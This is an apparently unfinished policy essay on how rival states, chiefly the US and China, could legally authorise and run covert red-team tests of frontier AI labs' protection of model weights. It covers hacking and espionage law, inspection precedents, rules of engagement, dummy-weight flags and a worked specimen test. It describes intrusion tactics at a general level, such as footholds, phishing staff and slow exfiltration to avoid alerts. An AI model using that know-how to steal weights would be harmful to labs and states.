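The main obstacle in American law is 18 U.S.C. § 1030, usually called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It prohibits obtaining information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing it without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Protected computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce, even some outside the United States. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, as a frontier model's weights certainly are. Deliberately passing on national defense secrets obtained this way carries up to ten years.

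Section 1030 exempts lawfully authorized work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not by foreign ones, whether British or Chinese. Perhaps the NSA could treat the test as its own activity, assisted by the foreign team. That reading seems untested, and a foreign government would be rash to rely on it when its officers could go to prison. A team working for the NSA would also be poorly suited to checking whether the US government keeps its promises.

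The simpler and more usual route is to get the lab's permission. If the owner of a computer authorizes an attack on it, the attack isn't a crime under section 1030, and commercial penetration tests rely on this. The section doesn't define authorization or list who can give it, so written permission from the lab would probably protect a foreign red team better than a letter from the president.

The lab should word that permission carefully. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled in favor of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. By the same reasoning, a foreign tester who read research notes in a folder the lab had opened to the team might not violate section 1030, even if acting on orders from an intelligence service.

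The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 fills much of that gap. Anyone who takes or copies a trade secret without authorization, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, faces up to 15 years in prison. The act's exemption for otherwise lawful government activity again covers only American governments. A lab that agrees to a break-in has not agreed to let the team take everything it sees, so the lab's permission needs to specify what the team may look at, copy and take home.

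Some laws apply even if the lab consents to the whole test. Anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction must generally notify the attorney general first, unless they are a diplomat or another acknowledged official. U.S. states, including California, where most of the leading American labs are based, also have computer-crime laws.

The president can't simply order U.S. states to honor a deal with a foreign government. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not make Texas obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because Congress had not turned the treaty obligation into domestic law. A treaty that promised safety to foreign testers could have the same problem unless Congress passed a law to carry it out.

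### Export controls

Letting a foreigner see technology can count as exporting it, and the export rules on model weights have changed twice in two years. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to a legal decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The department rescinded the rule, including its control on weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Hamamoto (2026), who writes about export rules for the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

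The older, more general controls remain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) discusses one of them, the "deemed export" rule. An American company needs a license before it shares controlled technology with a foreign person, even if the technology never leaves the country. A lab that lent a Chinese tester an employee's account might be exporting any controlled technology the account could access.

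The Commerce Department could issue a license in advance, but nobody could say exactly what it should cover, because the test is meant to find out how far the team gets. The red team's tools may need a license too. Since 2022 the United States has controlled exports of certain software for breaking into computers, so an American contractor might need its own government's permission before using such tools against a lab in China.

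### Chinese law

China's hacking laws are, if anything, stricter about AI labs. Under Article 285 of the Criminal Law, breaking into a computer system in the fields of state affairs, national defense or advanced science and technology carries up to three years in prison, even if the intruder takes nothing. A frontier AI lab could well count as advanced science and technology. Obtaining state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organization can bring a life sentence, or death in the gravest cases.

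The Cybersecurity Law separately bans illegally intruding into other people's networks and stealing data from them. Under amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026, officials can freeze the assets of any foreign person or organization whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity and have serious consequences. Previously, they could do so only after an attack on critical information infrastructure, the networks that the state considers most important.

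These laws allow a permitted test, since they ban intrusion that is illegal or violates state rules, and the government writes those rules. Regulations from 2021 specifically prohibit penetration tests on critical information infrastructure without approval from the national cyberspace or police authorities, or authorization from the responsible regulator or the operator. An American team may not know whether a lab counts as critical infrastructure, so it should ask for national approval in any case.

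The testers also need permission to take their results home. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations in China to get official approval before giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement. That rule arguably doesn't cover a red team, but China also restricts the export of what it calls important data, which would very likely include a list of the ways into a leading AI lab.

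The Counter-Espionage Law is the most worrying of these laws for testers. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered the theft of any documents or data that bear on national security and interests, as well as cyberattacks by foreign spy organizations on state bodies, critical infrastructure and organizations that handle secrets. It has no express exception for attackers the government has invited. Chinese members of the control team would also be at risk, because they would technically be helping foreigners hack a Chinese lab.

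The Ministry of State Security leads the enforcement of that law and is also the agency that would most like to know what tools the Americans used. A permit from the cyberspace authorities would therefore not reassure an American tester much unless the ministry had also signed it. The legal risk in China is that one powerful ministry may disregard what another promised, unlike in the United States, where a prosecutor or judge may disregard what the president promised.

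### Can a government volunteer a private lab?

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most frontier labs are private companies, and the draft binds them only through their governments. Each state promises not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry out banned training, and must open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. Each government would have to work out how to make its companies comply.

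The draft would allow up to 20 such challenge inspections a year in any one country. Both the United States and China would have to approve each one, so either could veto an inspection at home. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues do not propose penetration tests, but their draft allows each state to use "national technical means," the arms-control term for a state's own ways of gathering intelligence from a distance, and explicitly includes cyber capabilities. The parties promise not to interfere with these means or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. Taken literally, this promise would conflict with the job of a lab's defenders, which is to expel foreign hackers and encrypt secrets. But the draft also requires states to respect international law when using these means, so it can hardly amount to permission to break in.

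The nearest working model for making companies submit is the American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons and sends international inspectors to chemical plants. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask the plant's owner or operator, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason." The government can then go to a judge:

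- For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if the government shows that the treaty covers the plant, that the inspectorate chose the plant properly and that a few other conditions hold. Nobody has to suspect the owner of anything.
- For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

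Anyone who then willfully blocks or delays the inspection breaks the law.

Congress could copy much of this for AI labs, but parts of it fit a penetration test badly. The owner learns the chemical inspectors' names and the date and time of the visit, and the inspectors show their credentials on arrival. Announcing a red team this way would ruin the test, although the government could notify only the control team. A warrant must also specify the areas, documents and computers that the inspectors may examine. Nobody can list these in advance for a red team, and a warrant covering whatever the team can reach looks much like the general searches that the US Constitution forbids.

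The chemical inspections also exclude research data, personnel data and pricing unless the Convention requires them. Research data makes up much of what an AI lab has, and a red team would have to search through it to find a way to the weights. However, the ban on sending inspectors' chemical samples out of the United States for analysis would transfer well. A similar rule could keep the red team's logs, and any files it copied, on computers in the tested state.

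The US government could also persuade AI labs by making consent to testing a condition of their federal contracts. It can't do this for chemical inspections, because under the chemical weapons law nobody has to waive a constitutional right to get a federal contract or benefit. Congress would have to decide whether to give AI labs the same protection.

The president may also refuse an inspection of any U.S. facility on national security grounds. Congress would surely want the president to have this power for AI labs, and China would want the same. Each government could then exclude its weakest lab, or the one that does the most military work. The verifying state would at least learn something from a refusal. The chemical treaty gives little evidence of how states would behave, since no country appears to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years.

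### Who pays if secrets leak

The liability rules may be the most useful part of the chemical model. Under the U.S. Code, a company can sue the US government for what foreign inspectors do on its premises, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity, which usually protects states from lawsuits. The company must give a year's notice before claiming for loss of property, and the government uses that year to seek redress through diplomacy.

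If the company then makes a plausible initial case that an inspector took or disclosed its confidential information, the government has to disprove it. This would help AI labs a great deal. If a lab's unpublished training method turned up in a Chinese model a year after a Chinese test, the lab could seldom prove how it got there. The US government would usually need a complete record of what the red team did to prove that the team wasn't to blame, so the rule would give it a strong financial reason to insist on good records.

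The US government can try to recover the money, including by suing a foreign country that refuses to reimburse it for an inspector who acted on that country's orders. Inspectors who have cost the United States money face sanctions for at least ten years, and a foreign government that knowingly encouraged them to leak business secrets faces sanctions for at least five. The president can waive the sanctions on a government, and probably would if they threatened the whole agreement.

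Without a law of this kind, a lab would have little hope of compensation. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed an American's lawsuit against the Ethiopian government for allegedly infecting a home computer with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad. A lab that sued the Chinese government over a remote attack would face the same obstacle.

The chemical law also keeps companies' secrets from the public. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, but it lets the government pass them to the inspectorate, to other member states as the Convention provides, and to committees of Congress. A list of unrepaired security holes in an AI lab should not be shared that widely.

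### Cloud hosts, customers and staff

A lab can authorize attacks only on what it controls, and much of the hardware that runs frontier models belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies generally let customers test the machines they rent, but not the shared systems underneath or anything that belongs to other customers. A top-tier attacker would be willing to attack through the shared systems, but a red team needs the host's permission to do so. Even the Pentagon struggled to get that permission.

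Testing without permission could be expensive. Section 1030 lets victims sue if their losses, including the cost of investigating the intrusion, reach $5,000 within a year. A cloud company whose engineers spent a weekend investigating an unannounced red team would easily exceed that amount.

Labs also hold other people's data, including their customers' conversations and business files. European privacy law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries such as China, and an American lab's consent to a test doesn't lift the restriction. Since April 2025 the United States has also restricted deals that give Chinese companies or individuals access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, except where federal law or an international agreement requires them. The simplest precaution is to put the systems that hold customers' data off limits, but the test will then miss any easy route to the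 weights through those systems.

The staff are harder to leave out, because many intruders move around a network by tricking employees and reading their messages. Article 20 deals only with the consent of states. The International Law Commission notes that people can't waive their rights under human rights treaties, but that their free consent may affect how those rights apply. A lab could ask all its employees to agree, when they join, that authorized outsiders may one day read their work messages, but it is debatable how free that consent is if refusing means losing the job. California's wiretapping law also requires every party to a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

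### What could happen to the testers

Testers who stay in their own country run little immediate risk of arrest. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them is known to have stood trial. But testers who break into a building could be arrested there, and those who work remotely could still be arrested years later if they travel to a country that extradites suspects.

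Orders from their own government are a poor defense for agents who break another country's law. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbor, killing a photographer. France admitted responsibility, but a New Zealand court still sentenced two of its officers to ten years in prison. The two governments then agreed that the officers would serve three years on a French island in the Pacific. France removed both from the island early, and arbitrators found that it had broken its obligations.

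A treaty can protect testers better than that. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, visiting inspectors had much of the protection that diplomats get. Giving full immunity to hackers is riskier than giving it to missile inspectors, because a hacker could leave a hidden way into the network and then leave the country. It would be wiser for a treaty to protect testers only for acts within the limits of the test and to make their government pay compensation for anything else they do. Under the Commission's articles, a state is already responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders, and for what contractors do under its direction or control. The articles do not mention AI agents, so the treaty should make the state that launches an agent responsible for everything the agent does.

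### The Iowa courthouse

Even a tester with a signed letter can be jailed. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a security firm, to test its computers and buildings. Early on September 11, Coalfire employees Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police and showed them a letter with the phone numbers of state officials who could vouch for them (KrebsOnSecurity, *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security*, 2020). The deputies called some of the officials and seemed satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had the two testers arrested for burglary. They spent nearly 24 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail.

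The state had hired the testers, but the county had rights over the courthouse too. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said later that the company hadn't understood what belonged to the state and what belonged to the county. Leonard insisted that only the sheriff could authorize such work there, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

Even the state's permission was unclear. The contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not to force doors open. They had worked the lock with a plastic cutting board, which Leonard considered forcing. One of the officials named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* reports that the state's Judicial Branch then announced it had not intended the agreement to include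 forced entry.

The testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), give a different account in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*. They say that the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours, and that a state trooper who met them in another building checked their authorization and let them continue.

Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. After years of litigation, the county settled with the two men for $600,000 in January 2026. In the meantime, according to De Mercurio and Wynn, Iowa passed restrictions that dramatically limit such testing. If an arrest in one county courthouse could lead to statewide restrictions, the arrest of a Chinese team in San Francisco could easily end a treaty.

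In a test between states, an FBI field office, a California prosecutor or a provincial branch of Chinese state security could intervene as the sheriff did in Iowa. Each has its own legal powers and may never have heard of the test. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Iowa's officials asked Coalfire not to warn the local police and didn't warn them themselves. McAndrew said the company would probably insist in future that law enforcement know in advance. Two governments can't tell every police force about a secret test, but each could appoint officials who answer the phone at any hour and have the legal power to order the testers' release.

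### The legal instruments a test would need

Testing a willing lab might need no new American legislation, beyond whatever the agreement itself requires, if the testers stay in their own country and keep to the lab's own systems. Compelling a lab to take part, paying for leaks or guaranteeing the testers' safety would need new legislation. That could take some time, since Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the United States ratified the treaty.

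| Instrument | Who provides it | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that gives consent and names who can authorize each test | Both governments | Ratification, at least if it is a formal treaty |
| The lab's written permission | The lab | Only to compel a lab that refuses |
| Exemption from hacking, espionage and foreign-agent laws | Both legislatures | Yes, for reliable protection |
| Compensation for damage and leaked secrets | Both legislatures | Yes |
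| Immunity for testers who travel | Both governments | Probably, unless they travel as accredited diplomats |
| Export licenses and approvals to move data | Existing agencies in both countries | Probably not |
| Permission from cloud hosts and suppliers | Each company | Only to compel a company that refuses |
| Consent for computers abroad | Each country concerned | Depends on that country's law |

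## Writing the rules of engagement

A red team with permission to attack a lab still needs to know what to take, which methods it may use and when to stop. These terms largely determine how informative the test is, so two rival governments would probably argue over every one of them. They could start from the detailed rules that regulators and armed forces have already written for testing their own side.

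### The existing rulebooks

The most detailed rules are in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), which covers test attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial companies. During preparation, which takes up to six months, the company being tested forms a control team, decides what the test will cover and hires the attackers. In the testing phase, a specialist firm studies who might attack the company and how, and then the red team attacks for at least twelve weeks. During closure, the attackers and defenders report what they did, replay the attack together and plan repairs. A test manager from a public authority follows the test throughout and can refuse to certify it if it was not kept secret or somebody cheated.

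The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) made most of these steps binding under DORA, the EU's law on how financial companies must withstand cyberattacks and computer failures. The most significant banks must be tested this way at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote a more general guide for NIST, the US national standards agency. US military red teams follow a Department of Defense instruction (DoD 2024).

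All these rules depend on the attackers and defenders ultimately wanting the same thing. A European bank chooses its own attackers. In the American military, the NSA certifies the red teams, and Cyber Command and DOT&E can ask for the evidence behind their tools. A state being tested by a rival would be tempted to choose a weak red team if it had the choice, and it would learn how to block or copy the team's tools if it could inspect them.

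The verifying state should therefore choose the team, though the tested state could be allowed to reject a few individuals. DORA requires at least a leader with five years' experience, two colleagues with two years each, and references from five earlier jobs. This is a sensible check on competence, but a team of three is far smaller than even the criminal syndicate on RAND's scale.

The European test manager is the most useful part to copy. For a test between rivals, the manager should be someone neither government controls, such as a specialist from a third country that both accept. Much of the procedure below depends on this manager, who can hold information the two sides won't give each other.

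### The claim and the flag

The two governments first write down the claim they are testing. No affordable test can settle a claim as broad as "this lab meets SL4," so they should specify the red team's size, budget, time and starting position, and what the team would have to steal.

The rules of engagement must also state whether the test covers only theft. European banks must be tested against at least three attack scenarios, which together threaten the availability, accuracy and confidentiality of the bank's systems and data. If the agreement covers only the theft of weights, the test can leave out deliberate disruption. This makes the test safer and reduces its power by almost nothing, because a thief would rather not disrupt anything.

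DORA also allows the bank to base at most one scenario on an imaginary attacker. This limit suits banks, whose attackers are fairly well known, but it would work poorly for an AI lab because the public knows little about how top-tier attackers work.

One option for the flag is a short secret text stored beside the real weights, which the red team could read out to prove that it got there. This is simple and realistic, but a team that could read the text could probably also copy the weights. Reading the text also wouldn't show whether the defenders would notice somebody copying a very large file.

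The other option is a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, which the lab keeps in a separate but equally well-guarded place. An untrained copy of the lab's own model would be more convincing, but it would reveal the model's architecture. The random file is the better choice for a first test between rivals, because the tested state is very unlikely to let the red team near the real weights.

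To prove that it has captured the dummy, the red team copies it to a computer that the neutral manager runs outside the lab. The manager then asks for the contents of randomly chosen parts of the file. Because the file consists of random numbers, the team can't work out any that it failed to copy. If it has copied only a fraction f of the file, its chance of answering k questions correctly is f to the power k. A team that has 90% of the file would answer all 50 of 50 questions correctly only about 0.5% of the time. The manager can delete the copy after the check, and nothing of value has left the lab.

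The harder problem is guarding the dummy in the same way as the real weights. A lab constantly loads its real weights onto the machines that serve customers, lets researchers work with them, and backs them up automatically. Each of these gives a thief another opportunity. A dummy that sits untouched in a vault would be much harder to steal, so the lab should load it onto a few of the same machines, include it in the same backups and let the same employees use it. The neutral manager can compare the lists of accounts that have access to each file, with codes in place of the employees' names.

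A tested state could cheat by putting the dummy somewhere safer than the real weights. It might also put the dummy somewhere easier to reach, so that the red team would finish quickly without seeing much of the lab and the government could claim that the real weights were better protected. To prevent both tricks, the lab could put a dummy everywhere it keeps weights, and the manager could choose at random which one counts.

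### What the red team may attack

Under the European rules, the flags are only in the bank's most important systems, but the attackers may use its whole network to reach them. The same approach would suit a lab. The rules forbid some methods, including bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, destroying equipment without permission, and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Attackers may enter buildings if the bank formally consents. NIST adds that the guards should have some way to check that an intruder is a tester, such as a document or a person to call.

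Forbidding a route reduces the test's power if real attackers would use that route. Suppose that a red team free to use any method would break into 50% of the labs that a top-tier attacker could breach. In a quarter of those successes, the only way in is through a supplier, and in another 15%, it is physical entry. If the rules exclude both routes, the test's power falls from 0.5 to 0.3. In the earlier example, a failed attack would then raise the probability that the lab is strong from 30% to 38%, instead of 46%.

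The control team can make up for some of this by giving the red team what it could have gained by a forbidden route. If a supplier is off limits, for example, the control team can lend the red team the supplier's account. European testers call such help a leg-up. The ECB has a sensible rule that any information the bank provides should be something an advanced attacker could have found with more time and fewer scruples. The bank should not hand over the flag or turn off its security controls.

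Under DORA, a bank must explain why it has excluded any important function from a test, and the final certificate lists functions that were in scope but not tested. A certificate for an AI lab should also list every route that the two sides excluded. Otherwise a government could exclude its lab's weakest systems and then boast that the lab had passed.

### Starting outside or inside

A red team that starts outside tests the whole path to the weights, but if it can't get in, the verifying state learns nothing about the lab's inner defenses. Suppose the team has a 40% chance of getting into an open lab's network in ten weeks, and then a 50% chance of reaching and copying the dummy in another ten. The power of the full test is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the control team grants a foothold whenever the outside attack fails, the red team always gets to try the second stage, and the power rises to 0.5.

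The tested state may reasonably object that the foothold accounts for much of the team's success. The team should therefore start outside and receive a foothold on an agreed date if it is still stuck, and the two sides should record the results with and without the foothold separately. Under the similar European rules, the red team's plan lists the leg-ups it may need and their deadlines, so the control team can have them ready. Without such deadlines, a rival's control team could delay the foothold until it was nearly useless.

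The lab could also hand over an account that is of little use to the testers. A new cafeteria employee's account, for example, may technically be inside the network but give access to almost nothing. The neutral manager should choose the account at random from those that researchers use.

### Who knows about the test

A bank subject to DORA learns that a test is coming months before the attack, but its defenders are not told. Only the control team, the directors, the testers and the authorities may know, and they use a code name where possible. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. The Pentagon relies on "trusted agents," who sign nondisclosure agreements and may not reveal when an operation starts or what it targets.

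A signed promise means much less between rivals. The control team's members work for the lab or its government, and both want the red team to fail. The European rules would also give the control team a lot of information to leak. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) explains that, before the attack, the red team writes a plan of the steps and techniques it intends to use. The control team has to approve this plan, and the red team must report its progress at least once a week during the attack. A disloyal control team could have somebody quietly close each security hole just before the red team got to it.

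The plan and the weekly reports should therefore go only to the neutral manager. The control team can receive a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that anyone can calculate from the text and that changes if a single word does. After the test, the team can use the fingerprints to check that nobody rewrote the plan to fit the result. During the test, the team needs little more than a quick way to ask whether a suspicious intrusion is part of the exercise.

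This secrecy makes accidents more likely. A bank's control team can warn the attackers that a certain server crashes easily, but a control team that hasn't seen the plan can't give that warning. The manager would need engineers who know systems like the lab's well enough to do so, and the lab could send those engineers a list of fragile machines beforehand.

### How a lab can prepare for the day

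If the tested state knows when the test will take place, it can make the lab look more secure than it is without breaking any rule. It can double the security staff on duty and forbid engineers to change the network, so that they don't make new mistakes for the red team to find. It can also take away most employees' access to the weights for a few months and tell everyone to be suspicious of unexpected emails.

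A random starting date makes it expensive for a lab to add guards just for the test. Extra guards for a 20-week attack with a known date cost the lab 20 weeks of wages. If the attack could start at any time of year, the lab needs them for all 52 weeks, which costs 2.6 times as much. The lab may still pay for them, but then its security has actually improved. The three-year schedule of the European bank tests would be too predictable, and too slow for AI.

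The neutral manager can also compare the lab's security during the test with its security over the previous year. A few numbers would be enough, such as how many security staff were on duty, how many accounts had access to the weights and how many changes the engineers made each week. If the engineers normally make 400 changes a week and made 30 during the test, the red team attacked a network that was in better order than usual. The agreement could also require the lab to keep any defense it had during the test, including extra guards hired for it, until the next one.

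A state could also offer its best lab for testing and keep the others out of sight. Letting the verifying state choose the site would prevent this, but it might choose the lab with the most interesting secrets. A random draw is fairer, and it can work even if the governments don't trust each other or the neutral manager:

- Each government gives the manager a long secret number and gives the other government the number's fingerprint.
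- The manager adds the two numbers and divides by the number of sites. The remainder selects the site. With ten sites numbered 0 to 9, a sum that ends in 7 selects site 7.
- The manager tells the red team the result. After the test, both governments reveal their numbers and check the fingerprints and the arithmetic.

Neither government can control the result of the draw, because each has to commit to a number before it knows the other's. The manager could still leak it, but couldn't change it without both sides finding out later. The same method can select the starting date.

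Choosing sites at random makes it risky to neglect any of them, but it doesn't expose every weak one. Suppose three of a country's ten sites are weak and the manager draws two for testing. The chance of drawing at least one weak site is 53%. If the red team has a 50% chance of breaking into each weak site it tests, the overall chance that it breaks into at least one is about 28%. That chance would presumably be zero if the tested state chose the sites itself.

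### Duration, logs and observers

The European minimum of twelve weeks is short for a test that involves copying a file the size of a frontier model's weights. A thief who copied 24 gigabytes a day to avoid attracting attention would need six weeks to copy a terabyte, which would leave only six weeks for getting in and finding the file. The two governments can allow more time or agree that copying part of the file undetected counts as success.

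European testers must log everything they do. A complete log is even more important between rivals, because it is the tested state's best evidence that the red team took only the dummy. But anyone who reads it can also learn exactly how the team works. The manager could store an encrypted log in the tested state and split the key, so that nobody can read it unless both governments agree. Each entry should include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that nobody can later remove entries without leaving a detectable gap.

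The European rules are also a modest precedent for foreign observers. If a bank operates in several EU countries, authorities in the others can assign their own test manager or follow the test as observers. Observers receive a description of the test's scope, a summary of the results, the repair plan and the certificate. The bank doesn't have to repeat the test in each country, because the authorities recognize one another's certificates.

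Rivals would probably want observers to watch the test as well as review documents. One from the verifying state could sit with the control team and watch for tip-offs, and one from the tested state could sit with the red team and watch for attempts to read unrelated secrets. The second observer would need to stay out of contact with the lab until the attack ended, and would still learn some of the red team's methods. That is easier to accept if the red team is a contractor using AI agents than if it comes from an intelligence service.

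### Stopping the test and cleaning up

A bank's control team can halt a test at any moment if it fears damage to a system. A lab needs the same right, because even experienced testers sometimes break things, and according to NIST, nobody can eliminate that risk. But a lab could also misuse this right to stop a test that the testers are about to win.

The rules can make the right to halt the test harder to abuse without removing it. The control team may order a halt without giving a reason, but the manager adds the lost time at the end, and the lab may not use the pause to close the route that the red team was using. If the halts exceed an agreed total, the test is void, and the record shows who ordered them. A control team that doesn't know the red team's plan will also find it hard to time a halt to obstruct the test.

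Sometimes the red team finds a hole so dangerous that the lab should close it at once, before criminals use it. European control teams may start such repairs during the test. In a test between rivals, the lab should also be free to make these repairs, but the control team should then restore any access the red team loses as a result. Otherwise the red team would lose access by reporting a danger promptly, so it would have good reason to keep quiet.

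After the attack, European testers have to remove their backdoors into the network, shut down the channels that controlled them and delete any passwords they stole. The rules also mention switches that limit tools by scope and date. A built-in expiry date is especially useful if the lab has unknowingly backed up a copy of a tool, because restoring that backup a year later might otherwise reactivate the tool.

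The ECB prefers that most of this cleaning wait until attackers and defenders have replayed the attack together, which may be up to ten weeks later, because a bank learns more if the traces are still there. But a lab that has just had a foreign state's hackers in its network would want them out the same day. It could make exact copies of the affected machines for the replay, store them offline and rebuild the originals from scratch.

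The verifying state also has to worry about what the test reveals about its tools. After a Pentagon exercise, the defenders must destroy their records of the red team's addresses and signatures, the patterns by which they could recognize its tools. The Pentagon can enforce this because both sides answer to it. A rival state could promise to destroy its records but keep a copy, so the red team should assume that the rival will keep whatever its defenders recorded about each tool.

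### The report

Under DORA, the red team delivers its report within four weeks of the end of the attack. The defenders then have until the tenth week to report what they detected at each step. This order helps the defenders learn, but it would be a poor way to score a rival, because defenders who have read the attackers' report can search their records for any forgotten alert and claim that they noticed the attack at the time. In a test between rivals, both sides should give the manager sealed reports before either reads the other's.

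The Pentagon requires its red teams to describe vulnerabilities, exploits and methods in detail. The lab needs most of this information to make repairs, but the two governments need only the score, the list of excluded routes and a general description of what went wrong. The European rules already allow test managers to ask for reports without sensitive details. A similar rule would let the lab and the test manager keep the full report and give the governments a shorter version.

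### Beginning with purple teaming

Two governments that aren't ready for a covert attack could begin with purple teaming. The EU's DORA reverses that order, requiring a purple-team exercise within ten weeks after the covert attack ends. During the attack, open cooperation is a last resort. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), the leader of the control team must first suspend the test, there must be no other way to continue it, and the test manager must approve.

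An open exercise has advantages for rivals. Nobody can mistake it for a real attack, the defenders can stop it by asking, and both sides can find out whether their logs, halts and contacts work before anything important depends on them. People who have worked together for a month are also more likely to believe each other when something goes wrong later. The voluntary option Mitch and colleagues sketch for American labs is similarly gentle.

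An open exercise doesn't test detection, and it may give away more than a covert test. The defenders have to explain which alerts they rely on, which could show an intelligence service what actions don't trigger any. The attackers have to explain their methods to people who may want to copy them.

The best compromise is probably to hold the open exercise first, using well-known tools on a replica of part of the lab's network that contains no secrets. The result would reveal little about the lab's security, and neither government should count it as a pass. The exercise would be a rehearsal for the covert test, and if the two sides couldn't manage even that, they would find out with little at risk.

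### A specimen test

The following 26-week test is an illustration with invented terms. Two governments have held an open rehearsal and now agree on a covert test of one lab. The claim being tested is that twenty professional attackers with AI agents, $5 million and 20 weeks can't copy the lab's dummy weights, even if they receive a researcher's account halfway through.

The dummy is a terabyte of random numbers, which the lab put in place three months before the earliest possible start date. The twenty attackers come from a contractor that the verifying state chose, and four more people keep the log and watch for damage. Over 20 weeks, the attackers put in about 92 person-months, which places the test somewhere between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale.

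The red team may attack any computer the lab owns in its home country and may try to trick employees by email or phone. It may not bribe or threaten anyone, enter buildings, disrupt the lab's work, open customers' data, or attack the lab's suppliers and cloud host.

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | The red team attacks from outside |
| 11–20 | If it is still outside, it receives a randomly chosen researcher's account and laptop |
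| 21–22 | Both sides submit sealed reports, and the lab copies and rebuilds the affected machines |
| 23–24 | Attackers and defenders replay the attack together on the copies |
| 25–26 | The neutral manager writes the final report and gives the score |

Defining two terms prevents most of the likely disputes. The defenders have "noticed" an intrusion only if somebody investigates it and cuts the red team off from at least one account or machine within 72 hours of the first alert. The red team has "captured" the dummy if it copies the whole file, or at least 10 gigabytes a day for seven days in a row without being stopped. At that rate, a real thief would need only about three more months to finish.

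| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| A | The red team never reached the dummy, and the defenders noticed every intrusion |
| B | The red team never reached the dummy, but the defenders missed at least one intrusion |
| C | The red team reached the dummy but did not capture it |
| D | The red team captured the dummy, but only after receiving the foothold |
| E | The red team captured the dummy from outside, without help |
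| Void | Somebody leaked the date or the plan, or halts lasted more than 14 days in total |

Suppose the red team spends ten weeks trying to break in and gets into only one employee's mailbox, where the defenders notice it within a day and lock it out. In week 11 it receives the researcher's account, and by week 14 it can read some of the lab's source code. In week 15 a training run crashes, and the control team halts the test for three days. The log shows that the red team had not come close to reaching the machines involved, so the manager resumes the test and adds three days to the end. In week 18 the red team reaches the dummy and copies 12 gigabytes a day for a week. An automatic alert appears on the second day, but nobody opens it.

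The red team captured the dummy target starting from a foothold inside the lab, so the lab gets a D and the claim is false. The manager also reports that the defenders quickly caught the only intrusion from outside, and that nobody tested the buildings, the suppliers, the cloud host or the lab's computers abroad.

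## Keeping a test from being taken for an attack, or used as one

In the specimen test, the lab's defenders locked an intruder out of an employee's mailbox without knowing who it was. If they had traced the intrusion, they would have found hackers working for a rival government, just as they would in a real theft. A good investigation could therefore make matters worse instead of clearing up the false alarm, because the defenders would correctly identify the hackers but wrongly assume they had no permission.

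### Why an intrusion doesn't reveal its purpose

Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that two states that mean each other no harm will often still find it prudent to break into each other's systems if neither trusts the other. This is a case of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond. A state may enter a rival's network only to learn the rival's plans or to be able to hit back in a future war, but a rival that finds the intruder sees a threat.

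Testers, spies and saboteurs do much the same things inside a network. They look for a way in, take over accounts, move from machine to machine and arrange a way to come back. They differ only in the last step, when a tester copies the dummy file, a spy copies the real weights, and a saboteur waits for an order to break something. Defenders hope to catch an intruder well before then. They can't be sure of the intruder's purpose from its tools either, because software for spying can easily be used for an attack, as a roundtable on Buchanan's book at ISSF, the International Security Studies Forum, pointed out.

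According to a post on the Council on Foreign Relations website, when leaders have to guess an intruder's purpose, their judgment is likely to depend on how much they trust the intruding country, how critical the network is, and how threatening they find intrusions in general. Chinese hackers inside a leading American lab would look alarming on all three counts, as would American hackers inside a Chinese one. Leaders who concluded that an attack was imminent might try to strike first.

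An agreement to allow tests removes this doubt only for the few people who know a test is under way. Even they may be unsure whether a particular intrusion is part of the test.

### Defenders who don't know about the test

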